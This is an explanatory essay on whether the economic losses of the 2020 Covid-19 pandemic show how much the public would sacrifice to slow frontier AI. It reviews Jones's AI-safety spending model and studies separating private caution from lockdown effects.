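# What Covid-19 restrictions show about public tolerance for slowing AI

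## The 2020 economic contraction and the proposals to slow AI

Most of the world's economies shrank in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, as people stopped going to shops, restaurants and offices and governments ordered many of those places to close. Stock and Watson (2025) found that the contraction in the United States was deeper and faster than any other since the Second World War.

Some economists now use that loss to estimate how much a society should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, puts the US loss at about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) and treats it as a benchmark for spending on AI safety. From there, one could easily argue that if people put up with 2020, they might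 put up with slower progress in AI. That argument depends on whether the loss came from a collective decision to trade income for safety or mostly from millions of people acting individually to protect themselves.

### How 2020 unfolded

The virus hit some places weeks before others. *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19* (Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, 2020) follows the pandemic day by day with Google location data, measuring activity as the average of visits to workplaces and visits to shops and places of recreation. By March 1, activity in Seoul and the Italian region of Lombardy had already fallen by a fifth. Madrid and Paris followed, then New York and finally London, and by the start of April activity in all four cities was down by around 80 percent.

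The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used cellphone records to count visits to 2.25 million businesses in the United States between 1 March and 16 May 2020. Visits began to fall before governments imposed restrictions, and the drop was closely tied to the number of local deaths, according to a summary of their work, the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020). Many states and counties then told residents to stay at home except for essential trips, and closed businesses where people gather. Visits were lowest in the week of 12 April, and over the whole period they fell by about 60 percent.

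The US lost nearly 21 million jobs in April 2020, according to the Executive Office of the President. Congress had passed a large relief law, the CARES Act, at the end of March. Unemployment peaked at 14.7 percent in the spring and had fallen to 7.9 percent by September.

As economies reopened, Italy and Spain recovered somewhat in May, while Britain recovered only gradually. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones attribute this to Britain's slowness in controlling the virus, which led to more deaths and a longer shutdown. Over the summer, some US states came close to normal activity while others remained 30 to 40 percent below it. By October, a second wave of cases had begun in the United States and western Europe, and many European governments closed businesses again over the winter. UK output, which had been recovering since the summer, fell by another 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2021.

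Sweden's government imposed much milder restrictions than other rich countries did, and Swedish activity at first fell less than activity in Denmark, Norway or Germany. By June, activity was similar in all four countries. Jones puts the final death toll at about 1.3 million in the United States and more than 7 million worldwide.

### How much output fell

US GDP fell by 2.1 percent in 2020 on the usual measure, which compares a year's inflation-adjusted output with the previous year's (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The fall was concentrated in consumer spending on services, such as restaurant meals, flights, haircuts and dental visits, which dropped by 5.8 percent. That drop alone subtracted 2.66 percentage points from GDP growth, more than the entire fall in GDP. Total consumer spending fell by only 2.5 percent because people who were not going out bought more goods.

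The United Kingdom had a far worse year. Its GDP fell by 10.0 percent, a figure that the Office for National Statistics left unchanged in its 2026 revision of the accounts. GDP was 22.1 percent lower in the second quarter of 2020 than in the last quarter of 2019. Output grew by 16.9 percent in the third quarter, but this was not a full recovery because the growth started from a much lower base.

Earlier estimates showed larger contractions in both countries. In February 2021 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2021) put the US fall at 3.5 percent. In August 2022 the British estimate was 11 percent, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *UK economy shrank record 11% in 2020, worst since 1709*. Statisticians had trouble measuring an economy in which shops had shut and survey staff could not visit homes. They have been revising the figures ever since, so older articles on the pandemic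 use the earlier estimates.

US statisticians report quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would change if it kept growing or shrinking at the same pace for four quarters. The 31 percent fall that American newspapers reported for the spring of 2020 was a fall of 9.1 percent in one quarter. British statisticians do not make this conversion, so the UK figure comparable to that 9.1 percent is 19.9 percent.

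For Denmark and Sweden, the figures that allow a like-for-like comparison cover only the first half of 2020. Using national accounts data that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects from its member countries, Fernández-Villaverde and Jones found a loss of around 2 percent of annual GDP in Sweden and slightly more in Denmark. This measure adds up how far output fell short of its starting level in each quarter and expresses the total as a share of one year's GDP. In the UK, for example, output was 2.8 percent below its late-2019 level in the first quarter of 2020 and 22.1 percent below it in the second. Adding these and dividing by four, because each quarter is a fourth of a year, gives a loss of 6.2 percent of a year's GDP. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, using the data of October 2020, reported 6 percent. Sweden's 2 percent should therefore be compared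 with Britain's 6 percent, not with its year-on-year fall of 10 percent. The Swedish and Danish figures exclude any losses in the second half of the year.

Still, Sweden and Denmark had nearly the same economic losses by midsummer under quite different rules. But by early October, Covid-19 had killed about 575 people per million in Sweden, compared with about 115 per million in Denmark.

### Where the 4 percent comes from

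Comparing output with the year before understates the loss from a recession, because economies normally grow. If output stays flat for a year, people are poorer than they had good reason to expect. The better comparison is with the output that would have existed without the pandemic, and the best estimate of that is a forecast made just before it.

*The Economic Outlook for 2020 to 2030 in 24 slides* (2020) gives the Congressional Budget Office's January 2020 forecast that the US economy would grow 2.2 percent that year. With 2019 output set at 100, the forecast implied 102.2 for 2020, but the actual result was 97.9. Output was therefore 4.3 points, or 4.2 percent, below the forecast. The US loss is about 4 percent when measured against the forecast and about half that when measured against 2019 output.

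The same reasoning also makes the British loss bigger. UK output has grown by an average of 1.8 percent a year since 1998. Measured against growth at that rate, the 2020 shortfall was nearly 12 percent rather than 10.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the US figure. The match with Jones's number was calculated after the fact. Jones cites two earlier papers for his number, and one of them, by Fernández-Villaverde and Jones himself, had GDP data only up to June 2020. The shortfall also changes as GDP data are revised. Using the 3.5 percent fall that was official in February 2021, it would have been more than 5 percent. And the gap between forecast and outcome reflects everything that happened in 2020, including the relief payments that held spending up, as well as ordinary forecasting errors.

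It also matters that the loss happened once. Four percent of a year's output is about two weeks of production. FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) shows that US GDP then grew by 6.2 percent in 2021, which left it about 4 percent above its 2019 level and close to where two ordinary years of growth would have taken it. Stock and Watson point out that this was unusual, because GDP did not return to its earlier trend after any other US recession since 1960. British GDP did not return to its pre-pandemic level until the last quarter of 2021.

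### Costs that GDP leaves out

GDP is a measure of production, and much of what people lost in 2020 was not production.

The effect of school closures on measured GDP depends on the country. Public services have no market price, so statisticians usually value them by what the government spends on them. When US schools closed, the teachers stayed on the payroll, so the schools' measured output barely changed. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones point out that government consumption in the US accounts rose by 0.6 percent in the second quarter of 2020, even though many public offices and schools provided little or no service. The Office for National Statistics adjusts the output of British schools for pupils' absence, so school closures lowered UK GDP. Some of the gap between the 2.1 percent fall in US GDP and the 10.0 percent fall in UK GDP therefore reflects different ways of measuring output.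 The British method is more accurate, but it covers only the teaching missed in 2020, not the later harm to the children who missed it.

Stay-at-home orders also took away things that nobody buys or sells, such as the freedom to visit a dying parent, attend a funeral, worship with others or join a protest. An office worker who spent the spring confined to a small flat but kept doing her usual job there did not reduce GDP. The figures given so far also leave out isolation. People who lived alone went weeks without company, and residents of care homes went months without seeing their families.

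Public debt was another cost, as governments borrowed heavily to replace wages and keep firms in business. This money supported output in 2020 but left later taxpayers with the debt, so a country could report a smaller GDP loss by borrowing more. The borrowing also shielded people from part of the loss. In Italy, measured unemployment fell from 9.2 percent in February to 8.8 percent in June, during one of Europe's deepest contractions. Government schemes there and elsewhere paid firms to keep idle workers on their books. Statisticians also do not count people as unemployed if they have stopped looking for a job, which many had done because of the stay-at-home orders. Accepting a restriction while receiving full or nearly full pay is different from accepting one while bearing the whole loss.

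Including these costs would raise the total for 2020 above 4 percent of GDP. Nobody can say with much confidence by how much, because there is no agreed way to value them in money.

### Slowdown and pause

The proposals to slow AI concern a much narrower activity than going to work or seeing friends. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. A slowdown is any measure that slows the growth of frontier AI's capabilities without stopping it, such as a law requiring companies to complete several months of safety tests before training a larger model. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability or computing power. The distinction matters because someone can favour a slowdown and still think a pause reckless or unworkable.

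On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but this was not support for a pause.

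### What "tolerance" could mean

People who cite the pandemic as proof that the public will tolerate large sacrifices for safety tend to use "tolerate" to mean several things at once. They may mean that people cut back their activity without being legally required to, to avoid catching or spreading the virus, that people obeyed government restrictions whether or not they liked them, or that people thought the restrictions were right.

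A person's willingness to change their behavior without a law can differ from their support for the law. A retired woman might have stopped going out in early March, well before any order, and still been furious when the order came. A restaurant owner might have closed only because the law required it, lost most of his income, and still told a pollster that the government had done the right thing. Both would have contributed to the fall in GDP, though only he consented to the restrictions.

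The evidence therefore has to show separately how far people cut back before anyone told them to, how much further the law made them go, and whether they approved of what the law required.

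## The argument from pandemic losses to spending on AI safety

Jones compares the 4 percent loss with the danger Americans faced in the pandemic, which killed about 0.3 percent of them. Many experts believe that advanced AI is at least that likely to cause a catastrophe, so spending a comparable sum to prevent one could be worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the book-chapter version of his paper, Jones (2025) places the danger from AI within "the next decade or two".

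Jones supports the comparison with a calculation that doesn't depend on the pandemic. It uses the value of a statistical life, the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of that cut. US government agencies put it at about $10 million. At that value, escaping a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lasts two decades, he estimates that spending around 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

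In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) guessed that all the companies together spend perhaps $1 billion a year on AI safety, and said that $100 billion would be easy to justify. Jones (2026) repeated the $100 billion figure and the comparison with Covid in slides from February 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

### The spending rule

Jones models society as a single person who must decide how much of their income, y, to spend on reducing the risk of extinction. They spend x on safety and have c left for consumption. The chance of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. If the person survives, they enjoy the rest of their life, which has value V. A discount factor, β, makes the future count slightly less than the present.

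Spending one more dollar on safety means consuming one dollar less, which costs the person u′(c), the satisfaction that the last dollar of consumption brings. In return, the risk falls a little, by −δ′(x), and the person is that much more likely to have the rest of their life. Spending is at its best level when the cost and the benefit of the last dollar are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing both by u′(c) × c turns this into a statement about shares of income:

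x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ] × δ × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). The first bracket is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last bracket is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. So the rule is:

s/(1 − s) = elasticity of risk with respect to spending × risk × value of remaining life

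Jones fills in the formula with numbers that he considers low. He supposes that the risk is 1 percent and that 1 percent more spending would reduce it by 0.01 percent of its size, an elasticity of 0.01. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is practically the same as s/(1 − s) when it is this small. The optimal spending on AI safety could therefore be at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

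The value of life comes from long-established government practice, and the risk has at least some expert opinion behind it. But the elasticity is a guess. Jones says only that 0.01 seems plausible, and the answer is proportional to the elasticity.

### The baseline and the simulations

In his full model, Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1 percent over ten years, at most half of which can be removed by spending. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He places no value on future generations. On these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

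The result is nearly nine times the 1.8 percent in the simple example, even though the assumptions about how effective spending is look pessimistic. The difference comes from the elasticity, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum rather than 0.01.

Changing a single assumption can move optimal spending a good deal. It is 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5 percent, 5.9 percent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one.

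Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other assumptions over similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros came from runs in which the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. These percentages of runs depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't probabilities that he is right. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

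The baseline result is hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million, though. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Someone who valued their life at $10 million would value that reduction at about $33,000, so they would reject the spending.

The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of remaining life in single years of consumption, but the spending lasts ten years, and his equation in effect counts only one of them. Counting all ten means dividing the right-hand side of the rule by ten. With that change and his other baseline assumptions, optimal spending drops to zero and stays there unless the initial risk is above roughly 2.4 percent. At an initial risk of 5 percent, optimal spending under the same equations is about 8 percent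 of GDP a year.

So the paper's large percentages deserve less weight than its claim that current spending is too low, which is easier to defend. If the spending in the simple example has to continue for ten years to have its effect, 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year. That is still around $56 billion, more than fifty times what Jones thinks companies spend now.

His figure of $100 billion a year can also be checked without the model. It comes to about $300 a year for each American, or $3,000 over a decade. At $10 million a life, the decade of spending would be worthwhile if it cut each person's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. This calculation doesn't show whether the spending would reduce the risk that much, which is a question about AI research.

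### What the comparison with Covid assumes

The comparison with the pandemic needs five things to be true:

1. People gave up the output in order to avoid deaths.
2. The danger they were responding to was a 0.3 percent chance of dying.
3. The size of the loss shows how much society is willing to pay for safety.
4. The danger from AI is at least as great.
5. Spending money on AI safety reduces that danger.

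Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations and says he doesn't want to dwell on them. One is that the pandemic was short, whereas he proposes spending money every year for a decade or more. He also says there is little sense that the 4 percent was the optimal amount. He puts "spent" in quotation marks because no government budgeted for losing 4 percent of GDP.

He gives different accounts of who gave up the output. In the paper, individuals limited their economic activity. In his San Francisco talk, he said "we shut down the economy for a while" and "spent 4% of GDP". Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes the estimate as the loss from lockdowns and other public health measures. If individuals were looking after themselves, "we" refers to the sum of their separate choices rather than a collective decision. Some people also lost income without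 choosing to. A waiter whose customers stayed away out of caution lost his wages, whatever he thought of the virus himself.

To estimate the danger from AI, Jones relies on a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Unlike the Covid figure, which is a count of deaths, these estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that small changes in the wording of an earlier survey moved researchers' answers by implausible amounts.

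Shulman and Thornley reach a similar figure with a different method. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years: 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. They assume that the risk is the same in every decade and that a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. On these assumptions, each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years. For AI alone, the chance is about 0.6 percent, or twice the Covid figure. A lower estimate than Ord's for AI would reduce this number, but the estimate would have to be below about 5 percent for the Covid risk to be greater.

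The effect of spending on the risk is the least certain part of the argument. Jones's August 2025 slides carry the note "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" under the comparison, and the model relies on an assumed answer. In 2020 people knew at least one measure that worked, staying away from other people. The slides also list slowing down, with a question mark, as a possible way to reduce the risk. But the model takes AI development and the income it brings as given, so it estimates how much to spend alongside that development. The drawback of a slowdown is different, because it would delay growth and medical progress. Jones weighs growth against extinction in a separate paper.

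### What 2020 implies about the value of a life

If the losses of 2020 are treated as spending on safety, one can calculate the cost per death averted. Four percent of $85,000 is $3,400 per person. If that spending eliminated a 0.3 percent risk of death, the cost was $3,400 divided by 0.003, or about $1.1 million per death averted. That is around a ninth of the $10 million that Jones uses for AI.

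The price rises if the precautions removed only part of the risk:

| Share of the 0.3 percent risk removed | Deaths averted per 100,000 people | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | $1.1 million |
| Half | 150 | $2.3 million |
| A quarter | 75 | $4.5 million |
| A tenth | 30 | $11.3 million |

The cost reaches $10 million only if the precautions removed about a ninth of the risk. Counting harms that GDP leaves out, such as isolation and lost schooling, would raise every figure in the last column.

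Using 0.3 percent here is awkward because it is the share of people who died even with everyone's precautions, so it leaves out the deaths those precautions prevented. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) estimates those deaths with an epidemic model fitted to deaths and blood tests. In the model's baseline, Covid-19 killed 1.18 million Americans by February 2024. With the same changes in behavior but no vaccines, the toll would have been 1.98 million. With vaccines but no changes in behavior beforehand, it would have been 3.35 million, because most people would have caught the virus before they could get a vaccine.

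Atkeson and Kissler credit behavior and vaccines together with saving close to 800,000 lives, about 0.24 percent of the population. At $3,400 per person, that is $1.4 million per death averted. In the scenario with no changes in behavior, the cost would fall to about $500,000, though they consider that scenario implausible because people would have reacted to so many deaths even without public policy. Neither figure is the true cost per death averted, because the deaths cover four years, the 4 percent covers only one, and vaccines deserve part of the credit.

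Revealed preference means inferring what people value from what they choose, so the death toll people expected matters more than the actual one. In March 2020, nobody knew that 0.3 percent would die or that vaccines would arrive within a year. An influential early study from Imperial College London implied that 0.81 percent of Americans would die if nobody took precautions. People who gave up $3,400 to escape a risk of that size were paying only about $420,000 per death averted.

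These numbers may be low because people paid less for protection than they would have been willing to pay. Many precautions in 2020 were cheap for the protection they gave. An office worker who moved her meetings online may have avoided a good deal of risk at almost no cost. The $10 million figure applies to the last and most expensive precaution still worth taking, and the average precaution can cost far less. So even if people chose the whole loss, it is only a lower bound on what they were willing to pay. The numbers could also be low because Americans value their lives at much less than $10 million, though this is less likely. Putting $1.1 million into Jones's simple example would reduce the value of remaining life from 180 years of consumption to 20, and the answer from 1.8 percent to 0.2 percent.

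So the pandemic supports Jones's argument less than it first appears to. The large numbers for AI come from valuing a life at $10 million, and the experience of 2020 neither confirms nor contradicts that value.

### The age of the victims

Covid-19 mostly killed old people, which affects the value of averting a death. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) accounted for this in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, which estimates how much consumption society should be willing to give up to avoid the pandemic's deaths. Their formula multiplies the death rate by the years of life that victims lost and by the value of a year of life. They estimated that the average victim lost 14.5 years. They valued each year at six times annual consumption, or $270,000, by dividing the value the government places on a life by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left.

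With the Imperial College death rate, the calculation is 0.81% × 14.5 × 6 = 70.5% of a year's consumption. That is too high because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. Allowing for this brings the answer down to 41 percent. With a lower death rate of 0.44 percent, based on a study in Indiana, the answer is 28 percent. At the 0.3 percent that Jones now uses, the same method gives about 21 percent.

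At $270,000 a year, 14.5 years of life are worth $3.9 million. The $1.1 million above should be compared with this figure, which is between three and four times as large rather than nine. The loss of 2020 would have been worth bearing if it had removed a bit less than a third of a 0.3 percent risk. Other economists had used the full $10 million for every Covid death, and Hall and colleagues objected that this in effect assumes each victim had 40 years left.

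An AI catastrophe that killed people regardless of age would take far more years of life per victim than Covid did. By Hall and colleagues' method, avoiding a 0.3 percent risk of such a catastrophe is worth nearly three times as much as avoiding the same risk from Covid, which strengthens Jones's case.

In San Francisco, Jones cited the 2020 work as evidence that the 4 percent was "if anything conservative". It may well have been, but that conclusion relies on a value of life taken from government guidance, so it concerns what people ought to have been willing to pay and isn't evidence that they were willing to pay it.

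### What should be spent, what people gave up and what voters will accept

Jones's model concerns what a society should spend. His answer could be correct even if the pandemic had never happened and most voters hated the idea. People gave up the 4 percent in 2020 under particular laws, and a great deal of government money softened the loss. Whether voters would accept a comparable loss for AI safety depends on things the model leaves out, including whether they believe in the danger, who would pay and whether they trust the people in charge.

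Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can't base policy on the interests of people who may live in the distant future, because this would justify extreme sacrifices that most voters would reject. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people alive today, would still support spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They call such a policy democratically acceptable because governments already use cost-benefit analysis and the policy would benefit the people who pay for it.

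That is a good reason to think voters could be persuaded, but it does not show that they would agree, because people often oppose policies that would benefit them on average.

### Private and collective willingness to pay

The amount people will pay to protect themselves individually can also differ from what they would pay together, even if everyone is well informed and places the same value on life. Suppose a man thinks an evening in a crowded bar is worth $50. He would pay $30 to avoid the risk to his own health, and the people he might infect would pay $60 to avoid the risk to theirs. He will go if he considers only himself, but avoiding the risk is worth $90 to everyone combined, so he should stay at home if everyone's interests count. The risk to the others is an externality, a cost that one person's action imposes on other people.

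Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020), in *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, built this into a model of an economy during an epidemic. People can catch the virus while shopping, while working or through other contact. Those who haven't had it know they can lower their own risk by going out less. Those who are infected have no such reason to stay at home. No single person can noticeably change the number of infections in the country, so each person treats it as fixed, although together they determine it. Eichenbaum and his co-authors stress that this doesn't require anyone to be irrational or ill-intentioned.

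In a simple version of the model where nobody changes their behavior, consumption falls by 0.7 percent in the first year, mainly because sick people get less work done. When people can react to the danger, consumption falls by 4.7 percent and US deaths drop from 1 million to 890,000. People protecting themselves can therefore cause a loss of roughly the size Jones describes, without any government restriction or collective decision.

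The fullest version of the model adds hospitals that can become overloaded and a chance that a vaccine or treatment will arrive. Private caution alone reduces consumption by about 7 percent in the first year. Under the best policy that restricts everyone equally, consumption falls by 22 percent and deaths decline from 0.40 to 0.26 percent of the population, which would save about half a million American lives. People in the model value their lives at $9.3 million in both cases, but they give up three times as much consumption when a rule binds everyone, because everyone else then makes the same sacrifice.

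These numbers describe a bad case in which no vaccine or treatment ever arrives, and they depend on uncertain assumptions about how the virus spreads. The size of the loss also depends on the tools available. Eichenbaum and colleagues find that if the government could identify infected people and keep only them at home, there would be hardly any recession and very few deaths. A large loss can therefore reflect crude precautions as much as a high value placed on safety.

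Syverson drew a similar conclusion from the real pandemic. He and Goolsbee attributed only about a tenth of the fall in visits to businesses to legal restrictions, but he still saw a sound economic case for restricting contact "above and beyond the amount people will restrict themselves." His reason, he told Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists worked, was that people are careful only until the trouble of taking more care outweighs the benefit to themselves, and they don't fully count the harm of infecting others.

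With AI, the gap between private and collective willingness to pay is much wider. Jones calls his calculation selfish because it ignores future generations, but his model treats a whole society as one selfish person. A single American who gave $300 to AI safety would receive about one part in 340 million of the protection it bought for the country. She could sensibly refuse to donate and still vote for a $300 tax on everyone.

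Jones sees the same problem among AI companies. Each may want to slow down, but its leaders expect the others to race ahead regardless, so they decide they might as well race too. He suggests taxing the chips used to train AI models heavily enough to slow development and spending the revenue on safety research. People would be paying for safety collectively, so the most relevant part of the 2020 loss is what they gave up for one another's sake or under rules that applied to everyone.

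## How much of the contraction came from private caution and how much from law

Government restrictions and fear of Covid-19 arrived at nearly the same time in the spring of 2020. If a county's residents stop shopping in the same week that officials order shops to close, the order will seem to have caused the whole drop, even if people would have stayed home anyway.

To separate the effects of private caution and law, economists have compared places where people faced a similar danger under different rules. The best-known comparisons of neighboring places attribute between a tenth and a seventh of the contraction to law. Research covering many countries puts law's share closer to half, and a survey of American households puts it at nearly 60 percent.

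### Businesses on either side of a border

In the Quad Cities, a group of towns on the Mississippi River, people on the Illinois side were under a stay-at-home order in the spring of 2020, while people on the Iowa side never were. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared businesses within areas like this one, and within areas where both sides had an order but one side's came first. Illinois, for example, issued its order on 20 March, and Wisconsin waited until the following week.

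Their data came from SafeGraph, a company that tracks about 45 million phones, roughly a tenth of those in the United States, and counts visits to individual addresses. They left out employees' visits and places such as factories, where the number of visitors says little about output. They also collected the orders that counties had issued, because many of the worst-hit counties acted before their states did. The equation they estimated can be written in words:

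log of visits = business + area and week + β × order + γ × local deaths

The "business" term accounts for permanent differences between businesses. The "area and week" term accounts for anything that affected a whole commuting zone (a group of counties whose residents work in the same places) in a given week, such as frightening news. β is the remaining difference that an order made between businesses in the same area in the same week.

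Without the area-and-week term, an order appears to cut visits by about half, or by 42 percent after accounting for local deaths. Adding the term lowers the estimate to about 7 percent. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore attribute 7 points of the 60-point fall in visits to the orders. Two similar shops on opposite sides of a border both lost most of their customers, and the shop under the order lost about a tenth more.

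Limiting the comparison to borders with places that never had an order, or to places where the orders started at different times, hardly changed the result. People also did not rush to the shops in the week before an order or travel further to get around one, either of which would have made the orders look more powerful than they were. Visits fell by 8 percent when governments imposed the orders and rose by 5 percent when they lifted them, and the gap between the two could easily be due to chance.

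Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the analysis with data from the rest of 2020. Lifting orders over the summer raised visits by 7.7 percent, and a new round of orders in the autumn and early winter reduced them by 8.9 percent. Some of the new measures were only advisories, so the 8.9 percent drop wasn't purely an effect of compulsion.

The small total includes large losses for particular businesses. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30 percent and raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27 percent. These changes nearly cancel out in the total, but the gains at food shops did not help the owners of restaurants and bars.

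### Countries that restricted people less

Denmark's government announced a lockdown on 11 March 2020. It closed schools, universities and the border, and a week later it closed shopping malls, nightclubs and hairdressers and limited restaurants to takeaway. Sweden's government mostly gave advice. It asked people to stay at home if ill, to work from home if they could, and to avoid close contact with others if they were over 70. The two countries' epidemics had begun within days of each other and looked much alike until the Danish measures took effect.

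Andersen, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending*, compared the spending of about 860,000 Danske Bank customers in Denmark and Sweden. Spending up to 5 April was 29 percent lower in Denmark, and 25 percent lower in Sweden, than they would have expected without the pandemic. If the Danish shutdown caused the difference of 4 percentage points, law accounted for about a seventh of the Danish fall. In the published version, Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) give a margin of error that puts the difference between 3 and 5 points, and so law's share between 10 and 17 percent.

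However, the 4 points are a net figure. The shutdown reduced total spending by adults under 30 and increased it among people over 70, probably because shops and trains were safer for older people once fewer people had the virus. The law therefore reduced young Danes' spending by more than the average suggests. Covid-19 also killed far more people in Sweden than in Denmark, so some of the fall in Swedish spending may have been a reaction to an outbreak that stricter rules would have prevented.

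Sweden had restrictions too. Its government banned gatherings of more than 500 people, and later of more than 50, and let restaurants serve only seated customers. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* contrasts Danish "sticks" with Swedish "sermons". In this comparison, a Swede who stayed at home because the government advised it counts as privately cautious, and so does one who would have spent a weekend in Copenhagen if Denmark had not closed the border.

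South Korea gives a different kind of evidence because its government never ordered a lockdown and instead relied on testing and contact tracing. *COVID-19 Doesn't Need Lockdowns to Destroy Jobs* (Aum, Lee and Shin, 2021) studies an outbreak that began in February 2020 at a religious sect's gathering in the city of Daegu. South Korea had 30 confirmed cases before the gathering and 2,337 ten days after it, 85 percent of them in Daegu and the surrounding province. The sect had members all over the country, so the location of the outbreak had little to do with the local economy.

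Employment fell by 1.9 percent in the Daegu region that month and by 0.9 percent in the rest of the country. The local outbreak caused the difference of 1 percentage point. The region has about 5.2 million people and had about 2,000 cases, or 0.38 per thousand, so one more infection per thousand people reduced employment by around 2.7 percent. Using several surveys and dates, Aum and colleagues put the reduction at 2 to 3 percent. Restaurants and hotels lost 15 percent of their jobs in the Daegu region, compared with 6 percent elsewhere.

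Aum and colleagues report that employment in the United States and Britain, which had lockdowns, fell 5 to 6 percent for the same rise in infections. If those figures were comparable with the South Korean ones, fear would explain between a third and 60 percent of American and British job losses, a much smaller share than the Scandinavian and US border comparisons imply. But the American and British figures are simple correlations, and Aum and colleagues warn against applying an estimate from one country to another. Their method also misses the effect of fear that spread across all of South Korea, because it counts only the extra losses in Daegu.

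### Reopenings, and who paid for other people's caution

State-ordered shutdowns and reopenings generally had only modest effects on the economy, according to Chetty, Friedman and Stepner (2020). In *The Economic Impacts of COVID-19*, they tracked the economy week by week using records from card processors, payroll firms and other companies. Colorado let shops and personal services reopen on 1 May 2020, two weeks before New Mexico did. If orders had been holding people back, spending should have risen quickly in Colorado, but it followed almost the same path in both states.

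Households in the richest quarter of US postal districts accounted for 41 percent of the fall in spending by April, and those in the poorest quarter for 12 percent. The richer households cut back most on in-person services such as hotels and restaurants, which suggests they were worried about their health rather than short of money.

Private caution explains why the spending stopped, but the people who chose to cut back were mostly not the people who lost their jobs as a result. By mid-April, employment had fallen 38 percent among the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 14 percent among the highest-paid quarter. In the districts with the highest rents, small businesses laid off 30 percent of their workers within two weeks.

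### Estimates that give law a larger share

Caselli, Grigoli and colleagues (2020), in a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, used Google data from 128 countries to estimate how people's movement responded to lockdowns and to reported infections. A full lockdown, with every measure that governments used during the pandemic, reduced movement by about 25 percent within a week. A doubling of daily cases reduced it by about 2 percent, but cases doubled many times in the first wave. Going from 10 cases a day to 10,000 takes about ten doublings, which would reduce movement by roughly 20 percent.

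Caselli and colleagues found that lockdowns and voluntary distancing had nearly comparable effects over the first three months of each country's epidemic. One of them, Francesco Grigoli, later attributed about half of the economic contraction to each in a talk at the Joint Vienna Institute, according to the institute's summary, *Analytical Chapters of the Fall 2020 IMF World Economic Outlook*.

This may understate caution, because Caselli and colleagues count distancing as voluntary only if it followed a rise in reported cases. They acknowledge that people may also have reacted to announcements by health officials, to news of infected celebrities or to the lockdowns themselves. Someone in Lisbon who stopped going out in early March because of television reports from Italian hospitals would not count as cautious if Portugal had few reported cases.

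König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied GDP in 42 countries over the first three quarters of 2020. Their results depend on the method. Some of their estimates give an important role to the death rate, their measure of voluntary distancing, while others, which follow the same countries over time, make the strictness of the lockdown the more important influence. They also found that stricter rules reduced growth in one quarter and were followed by some catching up in the next, so the rules only delayed part of that growth.

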